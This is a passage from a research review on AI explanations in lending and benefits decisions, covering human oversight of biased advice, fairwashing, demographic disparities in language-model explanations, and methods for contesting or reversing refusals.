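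Both experiments used members of the public. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked without AI. Others got advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The screen showed how each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's grade, so users of the discriminatory AI could see that being a woman lowered it. The researchers had also told them that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

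The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI they tended to favour women, but with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

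Everyone who got advice also got explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations made people's choices better or worse. It does show that professionals may follow a discriminatory system even when the screen shows its preference for men. Gaudeul and colleagues gave the "fair" AI zero weight on gender by leaving gender out of its inputs, but as the two-group example shows, this doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

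### What a refused applicant can notice

If a bank refuses an applicant and gives "Postcode: −20 points" as a reason, the applicant cannot tell whether the bank discriminated without knowing who lives in each area and how the bank treated other applicants.

Asking people whether a decision seems fair is a poor way to find out whether it is. Deck and colleagues cite research in which people's views depended mostly on whether they got the result they wanted, and people tended to see refusals as unfair whatever the explanation. In another study, explanations increased perceived fairness even when the scenario had suggested that the system was unfair. A bank could therefore use explanations to reduce complaints without changing its model. Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should instead lead people to see a system as fair only when it is.

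Companies may have little reason to provide explanations that reveal unfair treatment. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by John-Mathews on what he calls "denunciatory power", an explanation's capacity to reveal an unfair decision. The experiment showed that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation with the least denunciatory power, because it brings them less negative feedback.

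### Fairwashing

Several studies have shown that explanations, including those from popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, can be used to make an unfair model look fair, a practice called fairwashing. In one study that Deck and colleagues cite, the explanations made a protected trait appear to matter less even though outcomes had become more unequal. They also cite a proof that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether the company running the system has manipulated the explanation.

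In the two-group example, the bank could truthfully tell every refused member of group B, "Your religion had no effect on your score." An honest bank might even believe this showed that its model was fair.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because inputs and outputs alone do not show what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. An auditor could change the religion on an application from the north and find that the score stayed at 40. But if the applicant had grown up in the other religious group, they might have lived in the south and scored 60. To account for that, the auditor needs assumptions about how religion affects where people live, which no explanation of the model can provide.

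Measuring approval rates requires no such assumptions. A regulator can therefore protect people better from fairwashing by obtaining each group's results and access to the model than by reading explanations the bank has chosen.

### When some groups get worse explanations

Explanations can be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) describes an audit by Balagopalan and colleagues of simple models that imitate complex ones in order to explain them, using data from finance, healthcare, admissions and criminal justice. The simple models matched the complex ones substantially better for some groups than for others. An average across everyone could hide this difference, as with the mole classifier.

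Veldanda tested how five language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) explained decisions in 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in details, such as a name, that suggested the person's gender, race, age or religion. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Veldanda compared the explanations by length, number of distinct reasons, tone, expressions of uncertainty, reading difficulty, variety of words and use of technical terms. Veldanda also measured how much an explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision.

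Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, but this finding is weak. It rests on the size of the difference within each pair, regardless of which person got the longer or more positive explanation. Two explanations for people from the same group would also differ somewhat, and the experiment had no such pairs for comparison. The average differences in a particular direction are more informative:

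| Comparison | Words | Distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities compared with White people | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older compared with younger people | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | −14.2 | −1.55* |

The asterisks mark statistically significant results. Veldanda made 25 directional comparisons and found four significant differences, when chance alone would produce about one. The results on religion come from only eight scenarios. Nobody rated the explanations, and a longer explanation is not necessarily better.

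The models varied much more. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words with Qwen3 and 12.6 with LLaMA. For some scenarios, Qwen3 wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Veldanda also told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every decision in equal detail. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

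A bank that uses a language model to write refusal letters could run a better test by generating letters for the same application under many names, with several from each demographic group, and checking whether the letters differ more between groups than within them.

### Choices that come before the model

Much of the unfairness in the two-group example comes from the bank's decision to have its model copy its loan officers. An attribution can show that the model penalises people in the north, but not that the bank should have predicted repayment instead. It also cannot show who is missing from the data, such as people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Mattioli and colleagues say explanations also cannot address inequalities of power or who takes responsibility for a system. To examine these matters, an auditor needs records of the bank's choices and the chance to question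 the people who made them.

Deck and colleagues draw on organisational research that lists six features of a fair procedure: consistency, accuracy, ethical standards, representation of the people affected, control of bias, and a way to correct mistakes. They think explanations can sometimes help control bias, but that upholding ethical standards and correcting mistakes require other measures, such as openness about the values behind a system and an appeals process.

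## Can people use an explanation to challenge a decision?

A refused loan applicant needs a different kind of explanation depending on whether the bank was right. If the bank refused the loan because of a debt the applicant really owes, the applicant needs recourse, which means knowing what to change to get approved. If the debt belongs to somebody else, the applicant needs grounds to contest the decision.

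*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats recourse and contestation as counterparts. A person seeking recourse after being refused a loan accepts the prediction that they would miss repayments, and tries to change both the prediction and whether they would in fact miss them. A person contesting the refusal says the prediction was wrong and they would have repaid. Huang and Grote point out that advice for recourse has to concern things people can change, such as savings, whereas strong grounds for contestation often concern things they can't easily change, such as race or age. A bank therefore can't rely on one counterfactual for both purposes.

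### Explanations that clash with common sense

People often judge an explanation by comparing it with what they already believe. If a bank's explanation showed that asking for a bigger loan improved an applicant's chances, most people would suspect a fault in the model. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a model and judging whether its decisions are defensible. They find this reliance on intuition unsatisfying, because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns that defy intuition. A strange reason might therefore be a mistake or a discovery. They argue that people also need an explanation of how developers built the model to find out why its rules are what they are.

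Wachter and colleagues are more hopeful that counterfactual explanations can help people challenge decisions. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of records about someone, and the GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data does not oblige it to identify the records that most influenced a decision. If a refused applicant learns that a different income would have changed the outcome, they know to check their income records first. The explanation doesn't reveal the model's formula or anyone else's data, but it also doesn't explain why the model treats income as relevant. The CJEU has since held that people must be able to tell which of their data an automated process used, which makes it easier to work out which records to check.

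Freiesleben and colleagues give a real example of an explanation that clashes with intuition. They trained a decision tree on 800 of 1,000 German credit records, tested it on the other 200, and then looked for the refused applicant who had come closest to approval. This person had asked to borrow 1,344 and would have got the loan by asking for 1,382. LIME also indicated that a larger request helped. Something had clearly gone wrong, but the model was poor. It was right in about 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.

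Even so, the clash does not show whether the model was wrong to refuse 1,344 or to approve 1,382.

### Mistakes somewhere near the applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues build this observation into a general argument. They judge the bank by its own standards, which are to lend to people who will repay and to accept a certain risk of error by setting a cut-off. A challenge can then establish a mistake at any of four levels, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

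| Level | What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Evidence the bank overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true figures did not justify refusal at the bank's chosen level of risk | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a correct intuition |
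| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's predicted probability is wrong for some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

A decision can be wrong at only one of the top two levels. A bank might reasonably refuse a loan to someone who later wins the lottery and could have repaid it. The bank misjudged what would happen, but no evidence available at the time could have shown that.

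A simplified version of their mathematical counterexample shows why the lower levels are too weak. Suppose that a single measure *x*, between 0 and 1, is an applicant's true chance of repaying, and that the bank approves anyone whose predicted chance is above 50 per cent. Its model predicts

$$\hat p(x)=\begin{cases}2x & \text{if } x<0.5\\ 2-2x & \text{if } x\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

An applicant at 0.2 gets a prediction of 40 per cent and is refused, which is the right decision because the true chance is 20 per cent. Another applicant, at 0.26, gets a prediction of 52 per cent and is approved, which is wrong because the true chance is 26 per cent. The refused applicant learns from a counterfactual that a tiny improvement would have led to approval. They can fairly complain that the bank treated two almost identical people differently, but correcting the mistake would mean refusing the other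 applicant.

LIME can reveal even less. When *x* is 0.6, the model predicts 80 per cent instead of 60, and LIME would correctly show that raising *x* lowers the prediction. That relationship makes no sense, but the bank is still right to approve this person.

Anchors, the method that produces short if-then rules, looks for facts that keep the decision the same when other facts change. In another test on the German data, its rule for one refusal combined the applicant's checking account status with a loan term of more than 31.5 months. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast this rule with an intuition that people with good savings should get such long loans. Ten people in the training data met both conditions, so if the intuition is correct, the model is wrong about some cases of this kind.

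Their argument is less convincing here, because their mathematical counterexample for Anchors concerns a person whom the intuition does not cover. If a correct rule guaranteed approval for people like the applicant, the applicant could use the rule and the refusal alone to show that the decision was wrong, without any explanation of the model. But such a rule is hard to find. Large debts can outweigh even a very high salary, for instance, though many people assume that such a salary is enough for a loan.

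Other intuitions have exceptions too. A lender may properly approve an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old with the same finances, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. When an intuition is wrong, a conflict with it is not evidence that the decision is wrong.

### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues then identify three kinds of evidence that they think can be enough to overturn a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. A developer makes many choices that could reasonably have gone another way, including some left to chance, and each combination produces a slightly different model. Suppose the bank trains ten models that perform equally well, and three would approve the applicant while seven would refuse. If approval is correct, seven models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, three are. A model picked at random therefore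 has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\min(\text{share of models that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

The calculation describes choosing a model at random before anyone knows its answer. It does not show that the bank's refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because the seven models that refuse may all be right. An even split would give the bank little reason to prefer refusal to approval, but a seven-to-three split seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it. Even when all ten models agree, they can be making the same mistake if they were trained on the same misleading data.

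Wrong data can give an applicant much stronger grounds for a challenge. Suppose the refused applicant really has an average amount of debt, and the rest of the debt on file belongs to a stranger. Debt's Shapley share of −22.5 correctly describes how the model used the recorded figure, and it would be the same if the record were true. The share gives the applicant a reason to check the debt, but it can't show that the record is false. The applicant can show that by comparing the entry in the file with their own bank statements. Running the model again with average debt then raises the score from 20 to 50, and the bank has to approve the loan or argue that its own model is unreliable.

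Both steps are necessary. If the stranger's debt were only a small part of the total, the corrected score might still be below 50, and the bank could fix the record without changing its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

The bank would also have to disclose actual figures, not just types of data. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a graduate student's comment on Colorado's draft rules, gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information", which gives the applicant nothing to check. If the employer explains that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

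The third kind of evidence is relevant information that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker uses it as well as possible. That condition is hard to meet because the bank's model has no input for a job contract, so a loan officer has to judge how much it matters, and applicants will mostly submit evidence that favours them. The proof supports letting people submit new evidence, but not reversing a refusal whenever they do.

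Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals could be costly and could expose company secrets. They reply that a right to contest decisions may be meaningless without such evidence, and that an organisation that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They think the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is strongest for the person's own data. For disagreement between models, they rely partly on a recital about minimising errors, which is not binding on its own.

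They also limit their argument to decisions that are mistaken by the bank's own standards. An applicant who thinks the bank should accept more risk, or never count student debt, needs to argue about the rule itself.

### What counterfactuals can reveal

Huang and Grote set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues. They ask only whether information shows a serious enough possibility of error to make the decision-maker review the case. The strange result about borrowing 1,382 would be useful by that standard, even though it does not prove the refusal was wrong. They test counterfactual explanations against several kinds of mistake.

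**Discrimination.** The statement "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to justify a challenge, but the employer might never send it. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a rejected applicant called Kenji would have got the job with another year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. A program that looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision might mention only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on either statement, because nobody can objectively measure whether a change of race is "smaller" than an extra year of experience.

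Checking every combination of protected traits takes many tests. A model might reject an applicant who is neither white nor male, and still reject them if only their race or only their sex changed, but accept them if both changed. With *k* protected traits that each have two values, there are 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 possible changes, which is 7 for three traits and 1,023 for ten. Even all of these tests together could miss discrimination through a stand-in for a protected trait, such as postcode.

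**An explanation can help people see that a general pattern does not fit them.** Huang and Grote imagine a health model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan. A counterfactual explanation shows that the model would not have predicted fatigue if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him that the prediction depended on his diet, but he needs some medical knowledge to notice that the pattern does not apply to him.

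Telling people what would have changed a decision (a counterfactual) can point them towards an error in their records, as Wachter and colleagues argue, but showing them the data is more dependable. For example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its file overstates her debt relative to her income. If the bank tells her "You would have been approved with debts below 40 per cent of your income", and she knows that hers are 30 per cent, she will realise that the file is wrong, but she won't if the bank mentions the size of her deposit instead. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm her record.

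As a remedy, Huang and Grote suggest letting people affected by a decision query the model several times with inputs they have altered themselves, much as Freiesleben and colleagues propose. The refused loan applicant could enter the correct debt, then test whether a different postcode would change the decision. This makes it harder for the bank to avoid a challenge by choosing whichever true explanation suits it.

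The system would have to limit the number of queries, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or learn private information. Many applicants would not know what to ask. To help them, Huang and Grote suggest publishing a short list of the inputs that matter most on average and providing case workers, like Vredenburgh's free experts. A case worker who had seen many refusals would know which questions had helped other people. This would be expensive, and Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is acceptable. They have not tested the system with real applicants.

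### Whether consumers notice mistakes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, published an experiment on how well people spot wrong credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications, each decided with the help of an algorithm. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals, and participants earned money for correctly accepting or challenging each one. The researchers based the cases on a simple decision tree that predicted missed payments from FCA credit data.

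Everyone saw the applicant's true details, with one of four explanations chosen at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it didn't use, with sources and averages for past applicants. The others concentrated on the factors the algorithm did use. The table gives the share of correct answers for the list of data, then the difference in percentage points for each other explanation:

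| | All available data | Factors used and their importance | Factors, sources and averages | The same, plus the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

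In the second row, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of past debt collection. In the third, it refused someone after ignoring their income of £280,000. People who saw the exact decision rule were the least likely to challenge either refusal. Participants in every group accepted the correct refusal about 94 per cent of the time, so those who saw the full list of data were not just challenging every refusal.

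Participants who saw an explanation of the algorithm were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to identify the most important factor. They were also more confident, but on average they made worse judgements. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the rule encouraged people to check whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether the rule was sensible. They did not test this directly, but it fits the apartment experiments, in which people who could see a model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes.

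Every group in the experiment got an explanation, so the results do not show that explanations are useless. Wrong data was also unusually easy to find because participants had the true details in front of them, whereas a real applicant would have to remember or look up their own. Whether the algorithm had given a factor too much weight was partly a matter of judgement. The results still suggest that a refusal letter should list the relevant facts the bank had but did not use, because a list of reasons alone can make an omission harder to notice.

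### True reasons that do not lead to approval

A person can act on an accurate explanation of a refusal and still be refused. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested this on 141,750 explanations that 20 language models wrote for refusals. The refusals were made under seven sets of rules, covering computer access and eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Because the rules were exact, a program could calculate whether changing the facts named in an explanation would reverse the refusal.

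In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit. It also owned a suitable home, which alone would have disqualified it. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

The general condition is that the explanation must mention something from every independent reason for refusal. If Δ is the set of changeable facts that an explanation cites, and each *R* is a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal, then changing the cited facts can work only if

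$$\Delta\cap R\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } R$$

The family was refused for two reasons, its assets and its home, so an explanation that cites only assets leaves one out. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95 per cent of refusals with several reasons could not be overturned by challenging just one. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact could remove all of them.

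Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts in 92 to 99 per cent of the test cases designed to have several reasons. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23 to 70 per cent. Performance fell as the number of reasons grew, and the commercial models averaged 84 per cent on cases with four or more. When asked for every reason, all 14 open models that had started below 90 per cent improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

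These figures are generous because they count an explanation as successful if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if the explanation doesn't identify that change. Arunkumar V also asked 13 of the models to address the applicant, then applied exactly the changes they proposed. The applicant would have been approved in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reliably show whether an explanation's advice would work. When GPT-6 Luna rated explanations for correctness, it rated a working explanation above a failing one only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it was asked whether following the explanation would work, it rated the working one higher 97 per cent of the time. An agency that uses a language model to write its letters should therefore test the advice in them against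 the agency's own rules.

The study used invented cases and no human readers, so its percentages do not describe real claimants. The results also do not transfer directly to credit scores, where a large improvement in one factor can make up for weakness in another. The refused loan applicant, for example, needed only average debt to reach 50 points.

The study is about recourse, but the same logic applies to contestation. If the agency had recorded the family's assets wrongly but was right about the home, proving the error would not win the appeal. Some people have no recourse. Arunkumar V counted every possible combination of facts and found that in between 45 and 86 per cent of the benefit refusals with several reasons, applicants could not reasonably make any change that would help them qualify. Advice about what to change is useless to these people, and a challenge is worthwhile only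 if the agency has made a mistake.

### What happens after a real refusal

None of these studies followed real people after a refusal, so they do not show how many ask for an explanation, how many then challenge the decision, or how many win. They also do not show whether the reasons US lenders must give for a refusal help borrowers correct errors or get credit later.

Even the success rate of challenges could mislead, because it leaves out people who never challenge. Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty ask for an explanation, 20 challenge the refusal and 10 win, all of them wrongly refused. Half of the challenges succeed, but they correct only a tenth of the mistakes. To estimate the share of mistakes corrected, somebody has to review a random sample of the unchallenged refusals.

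The outcome also depends on how the bank handles a challenge. Wachter and colleagues describe several possibilities under the GDPR. A bank employee might decide again without looking at the score, and an explanation of the score would then make little practical difference. An explanation would be more useful if the employee weighed the score against the applicant's objections, or corrected the data and ran the model again. They also warn that a new decision made by a person may no longer count as solely automated, so the applicant could lose the right to contest it under Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling reduces this risk where the person still relies heavily on the score.

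A lender could measure the effect of explanations by randomly varying its refusal letters, within what the law allows. Some applicants would get only the main reasons, others would also get the figures in their file, and a third group would get both and be able to query the model. Independent reviewers would then decide which refusals were wrong, without knowing which letter each applicant received. The most useful letter would be the one that got the largest share of wrongful refusals corrected, even if applicants said they preferred another.
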